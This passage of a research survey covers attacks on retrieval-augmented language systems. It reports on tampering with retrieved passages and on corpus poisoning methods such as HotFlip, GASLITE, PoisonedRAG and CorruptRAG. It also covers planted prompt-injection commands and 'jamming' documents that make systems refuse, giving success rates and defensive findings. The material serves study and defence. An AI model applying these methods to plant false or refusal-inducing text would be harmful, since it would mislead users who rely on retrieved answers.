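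A prompt that warned of misleading passages and told the model to put its own knowledge first restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers that Verify had displaced on earlier events. It changed accuracy with true passages by less than one point. Lai and Huang therefore offer a simple remedy for facts that a model knows. The prompt cannot supply knowledge of later events, and a model that always puts its own knowledge first would miss facts that have changed since training.

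### Tampering with retrieved passages

Fasolino's control with irrelevant passages, in which the model declined every question, was part of a larger study of false passages. In September 2026, Fasolino published a new version that replaced the original measurements. The study simulated an attacker who changes passages after retrieval, for example in a compromised cache. Simple rules replaced a name, changed a number or inserted a negation in up to three passages. The model received only these passages.

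An answer counted as "fooled" if it was correct with the unaltered passages but not with the altered ones. This included cases where the model gave no definite answer with the altered passages.

| Passages altered | Runs | Fooled | Repeated the false detail | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 418 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 511 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 289 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
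| 3 | 105 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The fooled rate covers only questions that the model first answered correctly, while the last two columns cover all runs. With three altered passages, the model declined far more often than it repeated a false detail. In 57.6% of the answers that repeated one, the model then said that it had too little information, so a refusal does not show that it had recognized the tampering.

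The first row is a control in which the rule found nothing to change in the passage, and the model lost almost no correct answers. In another control, Fasolino ran 147 pairs of identical prompts and got 115 correct answers from one set and 114 from the other, so random variation between runs cannot explain the effect. But the rows contain different mixes of questions, because some passages have no number or familiar name to alter. The model declined to answer 31.3% of the time in the first row and 12.2% of the time across all questions with unaltered passages.

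The earlier version had no such control. It set the number of passages to alter as $m = \max(1, \lfloor kp \rfloor)$, where $k = 3$ is the number of passages and $p$ is the requested share. Because $m$ is always at least 1, the supposedly clean baseline contained one altered passage.

It had also ranked the three kinds of alteration, with replaced names as the most harmful and negations as the least. Fasolino withdrew that ranking. The new fooled rates were 40.1% for names, 37.4% for numbers and 26.6% for negations, but the differences were too uncertain to rank them. The rules also made unequal numbers of changes. In cases where all three passages were supposed to be altered, the number rule altered all three only 6% of the time and the negation rule 37%.

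The model repeated a false name or number more often than an inserted negation, and this difference did hold up. The rates were 15.2% and 1.1% of runs, though the scoring may have missed some repeated negations. FiD had also tended to ignore negations.

The percentages come from the same small model and 37 questions as the control with irrelevant passages, and the 95% interval for three altered passages runs from 51.5% to 92.0%. The model was again told to answer only from the context. Like the Verify prompt in FutureBench, this instruction removed the model's main protection against a false passage about a familiar fact, which is its own knowledge.

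### Search agents and groups of models

False passages also turn up in ordinary searches. *SafeSearch* (2025) compared an agent's answers to health questions with and without Google Search. With search, the agent was usually more likely to endorse risky treatments, often because it had retrieved unreliable sources such as personal blogs.

When several models share what they write, a false claim from one can become a search result for another. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) simulated a network of agents that could talk, remember and search for articles that other agents had written. With Qwen3-8B, the agents accepted 84% to 88% of false claims in versions of the simulation with search and 7% to 30% in versions without it. Replacing BM25 with dense retrievers made almost no difference, because every method found the agents' articles.

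Debate between models does not reliably correct errors caused by false passages. Becker and colleagues gave a false passage to one, two or three models in a group of three, and compared debate with a majority vote among three independent answers. When one model had the false passage, debate was never significantly better than the vote and was sometimes worse, since the misled model could persuade the others instead of being outvoted. When at least two models had it, debate did better in most cases, by up to 24 percentage points when the debate ended in a vote. In debates that ended in a vote, a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points, with no significant loss when the information was true.

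## Corpus poisoning: how planted passages get retrieved

An attacker who adds text to a corpus first has to get it into the top-k results, ahead of millions of genuine passages. With a dense retriever, one passage can score highly for many questions, so the attacker doesn't need a separate passage for each.

### One text, many questions

In the earlier example about *The Lord of the Rings*, the question about the villain had the vector (2, 1, 0), and passage A, which answers it, ranked first with a score of 6. Suppose another user asks about the trilogy's filming locations, with the question vector (2, 0, 1). Passage B, which describes those locations, has the same vector and ranks first with a score of 5. An attacker then adds a passage with the vector (4, 0, 0). It scores 8 for both questions, so it ranks first for both, although it answers neither.

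Part of the planted passage's advantage comes from the length of its vector. Many retrievers use cosine similarity instead, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors so that only their directions matter. It would then score 0.89 with each question and rank second, behind A (0.95) for the villain question and B (1.00) for the location question. If k = 2, it would still reach the reader for both questions.

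Zhong and colleagues turned this idea into an objective. The attacker collects a set $S$ of sample questions and looks for the passage $a$ with the highest average score:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{q \in S} E_Q(q)^\top E_P(a) = \arg\max_{a}\ \bar{u}^\top E_P(a), \qquad \bar{u} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{q \in S} E_Q(q)$$

The two forms are equal because the average of several dot products is the dot product with the average question vector $\bar{u}$. The attacker therefore needs a text whose vector points in roughly the same direction as $\bar{u}$ and, if the retriever uses dot products, has the largest possible magnitude. To find one, the attacker needs access to the retriever but not to the corpus.

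### Finding the words

An attacker can easily compute a good target vector, but finding words that produce it is hard. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, calculate that a 30-token passage has about $10^{135}$ possible versions, far too many to try.

Zhong and colleagues used HotFlip, a method that starts from an ordinary passage and replaces one token at a time to raise its average score. HotFlip uses the gradient, which measures how the score responds to small changes in the input, to quickly estimate which replacements would help. Because this estimate is rough, it then computes the true score for the most promising candidates and keeps the best one. In tests by Su and colleagues, the replacement ranked first by the gradient was the best one only 9% of the time, and the best replacement was in the top ten 58% of the time.

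A single passage can't be close to questions on every subject, so Zhong and colleagues used k-means clustering to group the sample questions by the similarity of their vectors, then made one passage for each group. One group, for example, contained questions about basketball, and another contained questions about who had played various film roles. With more groups, each passage has to match a narrower range of questions.

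### Results by retriever

Zhong and colleagues used the training questions of Natural Questions to make 50-token passages, which they added to a corpus of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. The table shows the share of unseen test questions for which the top 20 results included at least one planted passage. Contriever-MS is Contriever further trained on MS MARCO.

| Retriever | 1 planted passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
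|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever-MS | 0.5% (disputed) | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| DPR, trained on several question sets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |

With 500 planted passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus, the attack succeeded on at least half the questions for every retriever in the table. It also worked to some extent on ColBERT, which stores a vector for each token instead of one for the whole passage. Fifty passages of 50 tokens reached the top 20 for 11.5% of questions, and passages of 250 tokens did so for 20.1%.

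The same passages also worked on unrelated collections. Fifty passages made from Natural Questions to target Contriever reached the top 20 for 94.1% of the financial questions in FiQA and 97.2% of the questions in Quora. The rate was lowest, at 69.6%, on ArguAna, where each query is a whole argument instead of a short question.

This transfer could have happened because similar questions appear in both collections. To check, Zhong and colleagues found the training question most similar to each test question and planted only the passage that scored best with it. The success rate on HotpotQA, which also asks about Wikipedia, fell only from 100% to 97.3%, but on SciDocs it fell from 76.1% to 25.2%. So for many SciDocs queries, the planted passages that were retrieved suited quite different training questions.

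### Why Contriever is easier to attack than DPR

Vector length explains much of Contriever's weakness. Zhong and colleagues noticed that their planted passages had unusually long vectors. When they capped the length of all passage vectors at 1.75, the success rate of 50 planted passages fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, while the retriever's ordinary top-20 accuracy fell only from 56.7% to 53.4%. The search that produced these passages did not account for a cap, so an attacker who knew about it might do better.

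*GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) shows how far vector length can distort the scores. For a query about the name of Hopalong Cassidy's horse, Contriever-MS scored the correct passage 1.97 and a planted one 4.29. The query scored only 2.36 with itself. Under cosine similarity, no text can outscore an exact copy of the query if the retriever encodes both in the same way.

Some retrievers give attackers less scope to plant passages with unusually long vectors. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) measured vector lengths on ArguAna in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*. With Contriever, planted passages averaged 8.51 and genuine ones 1.69. With Dragon+, which was much harder to attack, the averages were 70.87 and 65.65, a difference of only 8%.

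Training may also matter, since Contriever never learned from real questions matched with answers. Contriever-MS was trained further on search queries, and this seemed to make a single planted passage almost useless, because the original figure was only 0.5%. But when Li and colleagues ran the original code with five random seeds, they got 48.4%, and they suspect a typing error in the earlier paper. With 50 passages, they got 96.0% instead of 80.9%. Their other results mostly matched the originals, including 80.1% for Contriever with one passage and 34.5% for ANCE with 50. Further training therefore reduces Contriever's weakness much less than it first appeared.

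DPR's resistance is harder to explain. The reproduction found even lower success rates for the version of DPR trained on Natural Questions, at 7.0% with 50 planted passages. A poor search for words doesn't seem to be the main reason. Su and colleagues improved the search by comparing possible replacements at every position in the passage, where HotFlip picks one position at random. With one planted passage, this raised the success rate on ANCE from 65.7% to 80.9%, but on DPR only from 2.0% to 2.2%. The attack on Contriever hardly needed a search, since trying random replacements without a gradient already gave 80.2%.

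These rates aren't comparable with those in the table, because Su and colleagues tested on a random sample of 10,000 passages. The planted passage competed with far fewer passages, which helps explain why HotFlip scored 65.7% on ANCE in their test and 1.0% in the original study. DPR resisted the attack even in this small corpus.

### Word matching

The attack had no effect on BM25. Zhong and colleagues tried to maximize the average BM25 score over each group of questions, which produced passages that repeated a common word such as "what" 50 times. Neither these passages nor the ones made for Contriever reached BM25's top 20 for any test question.

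BM25 gives most weight to rare words, and different questions usually contain different rare words. A short passage can't include them all, so BM25 resists attacks on many questions at once. But an attacker who knows the exact question can match every word by copying it into the passage.

### Less time and less information

The original attack took about four hours of GPU time per passage. Li and colleagues cut this to 15 minutes by comparing the passage at each step with the average vector $\bar{u}$ instead of a whole batch of questions. The results were about as good, although they varied more with only one planted passage.

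An attacker without sample questions can use passages from the corpus instead. Li and colleagues grouped these passages and designed planted passages with vectors close to each group's average. Against the retrievers Contriever and Contriever-MS, the attack had a success rate above 80% on both ArguAna and FiQA when planted passages made up 0.01% of the corpus, or about one passage for ArguAna and six for FiQA. The attack barely affected DPR and Dragon+.

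Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and Kanoulas (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, also used no questions. In their method, a small network changes the vectors of all the tokens in a genuine document, rather than replacing words one by one, and a second network turns the changed vectors back into text. Training keeps the changed vectors close to the originals while penalizing words that the old and new texts share. The new text should rank about where the original does but contain nothing useful.

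On Natural Questions, the method by Li, Lupart and colleagues took 128 seconds per document, compared with 588 for the fast version of HotFlip. They describe the two methods as about equally effective, but theirs reached the top ten less often on all six datasets, including Natural Questions, where the rates were 49.0% and 77.3%. Results for the top 50 were mixed. The attack fills search results with nonsense and does not spread a particular claim.

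### Keeping a chosen message

An attacker who wants to mislead people needs the passage to say something specific. Zhong and colleagues tested this by starting each passage with a fixed false claim that the government was poisoning people with chemtrails, and using the search to choose only the words after it. With Contriever, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 84.2% to 11.7% for one passage and from 98.1% to 59.6% for ten.

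Ben-Tov and Sharif largely removed this limit with an attack called GASLITE. It also keeps the message fixed at the start, but it searches more thoroughly. Zhong and colleagues' original method optimized sequences of tokens, but an attacker can only plant text, which the retriever may split into a different sequence with a much lower score. GASLITE rejects replacements whose tokens would change in this way.

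The difference was large even when the attacker targeted a single question known in advance. With Contriever as the retriever and a fixed message in each passage, the original method got its passages into the top ten for 49% of 50 questions, while simply adding copies of the question to the message did so for 96%. GASLITE's passages ranked first for every question on all nine retrievers in the study.

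In a more realistic test, the attacker knows the subject of the questions but not their wording. Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight subjects, including Harry Potter, mortgages and vaccines. For each subject, they used half of the related queries in MS MARCO to make ten passages, then tested the passages on the other half. They also used 100 passages to attack queries about any subject. The table shows how often a planted passage reached the top ten results in a corpus of 8.8 million passages.

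| Retriever | Similarity | One subject, 10 passages | Any subject, 100 passages | Any subject, 100 ideal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | dot product | 100.0% | 93.6% | 96.1% |
| Contriever-MS | dot product | 99.9% | 53.9% | 62.0% |
| Arctic | cosine | 79.0% | 18.6% | 81.1% |
| E5 | cosine | 70.4% | 9.5% | 47.1% |
| ANCE | dot product | 61.0% | 12.9% | 39.0% |
| mMPNet | dot product | 55.6% | 5.7% | 18.5% |
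| GTR-T5 | cosine | 45.0% | 3.4% | 11.5% |
| MiniLM | cosine | 37.9% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| aMPNet | cosine | 26.5% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which each planted passage has exactly the average vector of its group of questions, whether or not any text could produce it. For MiniLM, even these vectors rarely reach the top ten, so a better search for words would help an attacker little. For Arctic, the gap between 18.6% and 81.1% means that much of the protection comes from how hard it is to find the right words, and a better search could remove that protection.

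Ben-Tov and Sharif also used ten passages to promote an invented phone brand against real competitors. The passages described a phone that deletes its owner's most important photos. They never reached the top ten for questions about buying a phone until the extra words were added, after which the brand appeared in the top ten for 76.2% of unseen questions. The iPhone, which appeared in almost 115,000 passages, did so about as often (75.0%). A language model had written the questions and many of the competing passages, so real shopping queries might give different results.

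In another case study, the researchers used MS MARCO queries to make ten passages about Harry Potter, hid them in the text of the seven books, and loaded the text into Open WebUI, a chat program. The program split the text into passages in its own way, often mixing planted and genuine text. A planted passage was still among the three that the program gave to the language model for 65% of 20 questions, compared with 5% when the researchers planted the message alone. These results don't show whether the model believed the planted passages.

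### More fluent text

The original attack produced passages of mostly unrelated words. GPT-2, a small language model, assigned them lower probabilities than Wikipedia text, which was enough to tell the two apart almost perfectly. Zhong and colleagues warned that later attacks might produce more natural text.

The method of Li, Lupart and colleagues produces text with a perplexity much closer to normal. On Natural Questions, its documents averaged 231, compared with 8,022 for HotFlip's. Its documents were still nonsense to a human reader, because text can be nonsense even when each word is fairly predictable from the words before it, which is all that low perplexity means.

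Ben-Tov and Sharif added a penalty for high perplexity to GASLITE and tested it on E5. The attack kept most of its success, and the added text was rambling but mostly recognizable sentences about the subject. A person who read the whole passage would probably find it odd. But the message comes first and is ordinary prose, so someone who read only the opening might notice nothing.

### Without access to the model

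HotFlip and GASLITE need the retriever's weights to compute gradients. Attackers can often get these weights because many systems use public models. If the weights are secret, an attacker can try passages made for another retriever, but these seldom work. Zhong and colleagues found success rates below 0.5% between similar retrievers and no successes between different families. In the 2025 reproduction, the success rate was 0.0% for most combinations of seven retrievers.

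GASLITE's passages did transfer between some related models, such as E5 and Arctic, which was trained from E5. The passages made by Li, Lupart and colleagues transferred better than HotFlip's on most datasets, but by a looser measure of success. Under that measure, a planted document succeeded if it ranked above the lowest-ranked relevant document, even if neither was near the top.

A different corpus can also make it harder to get planted passages retrieved. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) describes a small case study with 156,777 technical documents from a security company. In all three scenarios, passages made for general security texts and another embedding model never appeared in the results, while passages made with the matching model ranked first or second. Because both the corpus and the model changed, the comparison can't separate their effects.

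An attack can also work without the model's weights or a substitute model. *TROPT* (2026) reports success rates of 72% to 76% for ten passages about Harry Potter against E5 and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. The attack on OpenAI's model used only the vectors that its public interface returns. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore protects it less than the failed transfers suggest.

### Recent embedding models

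Many newer retrievers are built on large language models instead of BERT. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, attacked several of them with HotFlip, using full access to each model. The table again shows how often a planted passage reached the top 20 for unseen questions. All the models in it except Contriever and BGE-M3 are built on large language models.

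| Retriever | Natural Questions, 10 passages | Natural Questions, 50 passages | MS MARCO, 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78.8% | 94.8% | 89.3% |
| BGE-M3 | 6.3% | 21.2% | 6.1% |
| DIVER | 10.6% | 20.7% | 8.4% |
| Linq | 4.5% | 14.8% | 0.7% |
| ReasonEmbed | 5.4% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 1.3% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| ReasonIR | 0.8% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

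The Contriever figures are close to those for Contriever-MS in the reproduction, so the model tested was probably Contriever-MS, the version with further training. The newer models look very robust by comparison. But BGE-M3, which has an older type of architecture, did about as well as DIVER, so a retriever doesn't need to be built on a large language model to achieve low rates.

GASLITE's results for the same generation of models are less reassuring. With ten passages on one subject, the attack reached the top ten for 43.0% of queries on the smallest Qwen3-Embedding model, 53.5% on GTE-ModernBERT and 20.3% on Stella. For Qwen3-Embedding, the rate ranged from 25.8% for iPhones to 74.2% for Harry Potter. When the attacker knew the exact question, the attack reached the top ten every time on all three models. A passage that simply repeated the question after the attacker's message also reached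 the top ten every time on Qwen3-Embedding.

GASLITE searches more effectively than HotFlip, uses longer passages, and had to cover only one subject, while the HotFlip passages had to cover the whole range of Natural Questions or MS MARCO. The low rates in the table therefore show that these models resist a broad attack with an older method, but are little evidence of how they would respond to a targeted attack with a newer one.

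### What geometry explains

The dot product accounts for Contriever's extreme results, but not for all the differences between retrievers. GASLITE succeeded twice as often on mMPNet, which uses dot products, as on aMPNet, which has the same pretrained base but uses cosine similarity. However, the two models were also trained differently, and two other cosine models, Arctic and E5, were easier to attack than mMPNet or ANCE.

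For cosine models, Ben-Tov and Sharif cite how evenly the vectors are spread across directions. If the vectors point in random directions in 768 dimensions, the similarity between two unrelated texts should be close to 0. In some models, the vectors lie in a narrow cone instead (anisotropy). The question vectors are then close together, so one well-placed passage can be near many of them.

E5 is more crowded than MiniLM and easier to attack. The average similarity between an unrelated message and a question was 0.685 in E5 and 0.016 in MiniLM. GASLITE succeeded on 70.4% of queries about a known subject with E5 and 37.9% with MiniLM. GTR-T5 falls between them on both measures, and aMPNet is lowest on both. But Arctic was the easiest cosine model to attack, with an average similarity of only 0.166, so crowding can't be the whole explanation.

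On every retriever tested, an attacker needed fewer planted passages to target questions about a single subject than to target queries in general, because questions about one subject occupy a smaller part of the embedding space.

These are correlations across a handful of models that also differ in training data and design. In the 2026 tests, Li and colleagues trained a retriever to spread its vectors more evenly, but this did not consistently make it more robust. Larger models in the Qwen3 family tended to be more robust, but the cause is unclear. The GASLITE study did not include DPR among its nine retrievers, so DPR's resistance to the original attack still has no tested explanation, and nobody has shown whether it would also resist the stronger one.

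## Planted passages that change the answer

A planted passage that reaches the top-k may still not change the answer, because the reader may not use it. Zou and colleagues therefore require an attack to meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the retriever returns the planted passage for the question the attacker has chosen. The generation condition is that the reader gives the attacker's answer when that passage is its only context. The word sequences that Zhong and colleagues optimized met the first condition but not the second.

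### The arithmetic of joint success

For a single planted passage, the chance of success is a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{attacker's answer} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

Suppose the retriever returns the planted passage for 90% of the targeted questions, and the reader then gives the attacker's answer 80% of the time. The attack succeeds on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the questions. Perfect retrieval would raise that only to 80%. If the reader gave the attacker's answer 2% of the time, the attack would succeed on no more than 2% of the questions, even with perfect retrieval.

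When an attacker plants several passages for one question, the second factor depends on how many of them reach the reader. Zou and colleagues measured this by giving Google's PaLM 2 five passages per question. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer.

| Question set | 1 of 5 planted | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
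| HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| MS MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

One planted passage among five was enough to change the answer about half the time, possibly because the other four contained little support for the correct answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that for most of their targets from Natural Questions, only one of the top five passages supported the correct answer.

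Now suppose that an attacker plants five passages, and that each has an even chance of reaching the top five, independently of the others. The chances that exactly one, two, three, four or five of them get there are 5/32, 10/32, 10/32, 5/32 and 1/32. With the success rates for Natural Questions, the attack works with a probability of

$$\frac{5(0.48)+10(0.76)+10(0.84)+5(0.90)+1(1.00)}{32} \approx 0.75$$

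A single planted passage with the same chance of retrieval would succeed only 0.5 × 0.48 = 24% of the time, so extra passages can make up for unreliable retrieval. In practice they help less than this, because five texts making the same claim tend to all reach the top five or all miss it.

An attack can also work without meeting Zou and colleagues' generation condition. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) describes planted passages that work only in combination with honest evidence. For example, a planted passage might say that the head of Microsoft now runs OpenAI too, without giving a name. The honest report on Satya Nadella's investment would then supply the name. A filter that judged each passage by the answer the model gives from it alone could miss both.

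### PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues built their attack, PoisonedRAG, around the two conditions. Each planted passage combines a false text of about 30 words with a second text that makes the passage resemble the question. A language model writes the false text and checks that it leads to the attacker's answer when it is the only context, which took about two attempts on average. An attacker who has the retriever's weights can tune the second text with HotFlip, while one without them uses the question itself. In both cases the attacker knows the question but cannot see the corpus or query the reader.

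The main experiments targeted 100 questions from each of three sets. The researchers planted five passages per question, and Contriever returned the five top-ranked passages. They tested eight readers, from the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and Llama 2 models to GPT-4. The table gives the range of results.

| Question set | Passages in corpus | Planted share of top five, weights unknown | Planted share, weights known | Attack success, weights unknown | Attack success, weights known |
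|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 96% | 100% | 88–97% | 94–99% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 100% | 100% | 93–99% | 91–99% |
| MS MARCO | 8.8 million | 89% | 94% | 89–96% | 74–93% |

Knowing the retriever's weights made little difference. Weights matter a great deal when an attacker has to cover questions not known in advance, but an attacker who knows the question can include it in the passage, which then scores highly with almost any retriever. Replacing Contriever with Contriever-MS or ANCE left success on Natural Questions at 95% or more. Using the weights to tune the passage sometimes lowered the success rate. With Llama-2-13B on MS MARCO, it was 91% without the weights and 74% with them. Zou and colleagues suspect that the tuned words slightly disturbed the passage's meaning, and that repeating the question makes the language model more likely to give the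 planted answer.

The size of the corpus hardly mattered either. With all 21 million passages of the 2018 Wikipedia, PoisonedRAG still succeeded on 95% of the targets from Natural Questions. A planted passage only has to outscore the best few genuine ones, and adding millions of passages about other subjects does not raise the scores it has to beat.

Zou and colleagues also planted each part alone. On Natural Questions, the question without the false text filled the top five places but succeeded only 3% of the time, while the false text without the question took 48% of the places and succeeded 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, the false text alone took 99% of the places and always succeeded, presumably because it already named the people and things that the question asked about.

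The attack has almost no effect on questions it does not target. Of 1,000 such questions, 0.3% retrieved a planted passage when the attacker did not know the weights, and none got a different answer as a result. An operator who tested the system on a sample of ordinary questions would probably not notice the attack.

Some attacks failed because a genuine passage was retrieved with the false ones. When GPT-4 was asked who wrote "What Child Is This?", one of the top five passages was genuine, and the model correctly named William Chatterton Dix. Other attacks failed because the false passage itself contained the correct answer. One passage called the acetate ion the "sulfate ion" but also mentioned its usual name, which GPT-3.5 gave as its answer.

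With five planted passages and k = 5, the attacker can fill the whole retrieved list, and on Natural Questions the planted passages took up 96% of it. The headline success rate of 97% therefore mostly measures whether a model repeats a false claim when it has almost nothing else to read.

### Making the system refuse

Some attackers may want a model to give no answer rather than a false one. For instance, a business owner might want to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) call blocking an answer "jamming" in *Machine Against the RAG*. They argue that it is harder to notice than a false answer, because language models often decline to answer and a refusal contains no claim to check.

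The attacker plants one document per question. One part repeats the question so that the system retrieves the document. The attacker improves the other part by trial and error, asking the system the question after each change and keeping the changes that bring its reply closer to a refusal. The search took 160 rounds on average with 32 new candidates each, or roughly 5,000 trial replies per document. The attacker doesn't need to know which models the system uses, but must be able to edit the document and query the system many times without anyone intervening.

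The retriever returned more than 97% of these documents for their questions. Six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters then stopped answering between 28% and 73% of the questions they had answered before, depending on the model, corpus, retriever and type of refusal. The content of the documents caused this effect, not just the fact that they replaced honest ones. Documents made for one model rarely worked on another. When Shafran and colleagues tried them on the other models in the group, at most 19% of the questions went unanswered.

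The results for larger models are inconclusive. When Shafran and colleagues reused documents made for the smaller models, the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was more vulnerable than the 70-billion-parameter one. In a test with only ten questions, documents optimized directly against GPT-4o blocked one answer, and those for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash blocked three each. The researchers think larger models may be more vulnerable, but they also think the type of refusal and the model's safety training matter. Models with higher scores on an existing safety benchmark tended to be easier to jam. The researchers suggest that models score higher partly because they are reluctant to produce unsafe text, and that jamming exploits this reluctance.

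### Attacking with a single passage

Planting five passages for each question is conspicuous and not always possible. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduces CorruptRAG, an attack that plants only one. That passage has to outweigh any genuine evidence retrieved with it. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) points out that such attacks present the false answer as a correction or an update, sometimes with signs of authority or a recent date, so the genuine passages look outdated rather than contradictory. This exploits the model's preference for newer sources, which retrieval systems need in order to follow real changes.

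A baseline for these attacks is the 48% that Zou and colleagues measured for one ordinary false passage among five. Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods, but they planted five CorruptRAG passages per question instead of one. On Natural Questions, with GPT-4o mini answering, one version of CorruptRAG succeeded 88% of the time and PoisonedRAG 62%. The two attacks took almost the same share of the retrieved places (95% and 96%), so CorruptRAG's advantage came from its passages' effect on the model's answers rather than from retrieval.

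### Instructions instead of false claims

A planted passage can also contain a command to the model, a technique known as prompt injection. The attack works if the model treats text in a retrieved document as if it came from the user or the developer, so the passage does not need to contain a plausible false story.

The studies disagree on whether planted commands work better than false claims. On Natural Questions, Zou and colleagues found that commands succeeded 62% of the time, against 97% for the false claims of PoisonedRAG. Zhang and colleagues found the reverse, with 94% for commands and 62% for PoisonedRAG. Part of the difference comes from retrieval, since commands took 73% of the retrieved places in Zou's study and scored 0.91 out of 1 for retrieval in Zhang's. The studies also used different language models to read the passages, and models vary in how readily they follow instructions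 inside a document.

Planted commands are easier to defend against than planted false claims. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, because a document can answer a question without containing any. But training the model to ignore factual statements in that text would defeat the purpose of retrieval.

### When honest passages compete

Zhang and colleagues ran 13 attacks on five question sets, then repeated them after adding 5 or 30 correct passages to the corpus for each targeted question. In every test, Contriever retrieved the top five passages and GPT-4o mini answered from them. The table shows attack success on Natural Questions.

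| Attack | Original corpus | 5 correct passages added | 30 correct passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, weights unknown | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| PoisonedRAG, weights known | 64% | 15% | 5% |
| CorruptRAG, stronger version | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| Command to give a false answer, weights known | 97% | 14% | 10% |
| Command to refuse | 85% | 3% | 2% |
| Jamming by trial and error | 59% | 1% | 1% |

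PoisonedRAG's initial success rate in Zhang and colleagues' tests was 62%, compared with the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported. Zhang and colleagues traced much of the gap to GPT-4o mini, which they had used to write the false texts and which often failed to produce one that worked. When they used GPT-4.1 to write the texts and kept the same model to read them, success rose to 84%. As attackers get access to better models, low success rates measured with a weak writing model will become less reassuring.

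Adding five correct passages per question then removed most of the remaining success. Part of the drop came from retrieval, where PoisonedRAG's share of the top five passages fell from 96% to 48%. But its success fell by more than four-fifths, so the correct passages must also have influenced the reader. The false texts that Zou and colleagues planted without the question also took 48% of the places on Natural Questions, yet they succeeded 69% of the time. The readers differed, but so did the other retrieved passages. Many of these stated the answer in the expanded corpus, whereas those in the original corpus often contained nothing about it.

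The added passages were unusually strong competitors because GPT-4o mini wrote them specifically to support the correct answer, and each began with the targeted question, as PoisonedRAG's passages do. Few real documents match one question so closely, and a real corpus seldom has 30 that do. The original corpus and the expanded ones are better seen as two extremes. A widely reported fact might fall between them, while a detail that appears in a single company document would be close to the original corpus or worse.

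Even when an attack fails to produce the attacker's answer, it can stop the system from giving the correct one. With five correct passages added and no attack, the system answered 98% of the questions correctly. Under PoisonedRAG it answered 65% correctly, gave the attacker's answer to 11%, and gave neither answer to about a quarter. The 11% success rate therefore greatly understates the damage if the attacker only wants to make the system unreliable.

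The CorruptRAG attack held up best, succeeding 50% of the time with five correct passages added. On MS MARCO, it still succeeded 44% of the time with 30 added. Correct passages appear to be less effective when the planted passage gives the model a reason to discount them.

### Longer lists

PoisonedRAG can succeed even when planted passages fill only a small part of the retrieved list. Zou and colleagues planted five passages per question and retrieved 50, so about a tenth of the list was false. On HotpotQA, the attack succeeded 41% of the time without access to the retriever's weights and 43% with access.

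Zhang and colleagues found that on the original version of Natural Questions, most attacks stayed highly effective regardless of k, because raising k mainly added irrelevant passages. On the expanded versions, raising k added more planted passages but also more correct ones, and most attacks did not become more effective. Raising k therefore helps mainly when the corpus contains further evidence to retrieve.

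### Other kinds of system

PoisonedRAG succeeded less often against more elaborate systems. Zou and colleagues tested it on Self-RAG, whose model decides when to use retrieved text and criticizes its own output, and on CRAG, which grades retrieved passages before using them. The attack still succeeded on 77% of the Natural Questions targets with Self-RAG and 78% with CRAG. Both systems try to keep irrelevant passages from harming the answer, but a planted passage is relevant to the question it targets.

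An agent that alternated between reasoning and searching gave the attacker's answer to 72% of the targeted questions from Natural Questions, 58% from HotpotQA and 52% from MS MARCO. Such an agent writes its own search queries, so the attacker no longer knows exactly what text the retriever will receive. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect in conversations, where the system rewrites the user's last message to include earlier context. Attacks designed for the original question became less effective because the rewritten question retrieved fewer of the planted passages. The researchers also found that FLARE, which skips retrieval when the model is confident in its own answer, was much more robust. That protection applies only to questions the model can answer from what it learned in training.

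The retriever's similarity measure can affect an attack's success as much as the reader model does. Phantom, one attack in the benchmark, tries to make the system refuse every question that contains a chosen word. On Natural Questions, it succeeded 97% of the time when the retriever used dot products and never when it used cosine similarity. Like Contriever's weakness to long vectors, this vulnerability came largely from how the retriever computes scores.

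### Knowing the question

Most of these tests assume that the attacker knows the question word for word. Shafran and colleagues defend this assumption for systems that fill in standard questionnaires or use a fixed set of queries. But members of the public phrase their questions in many ways.

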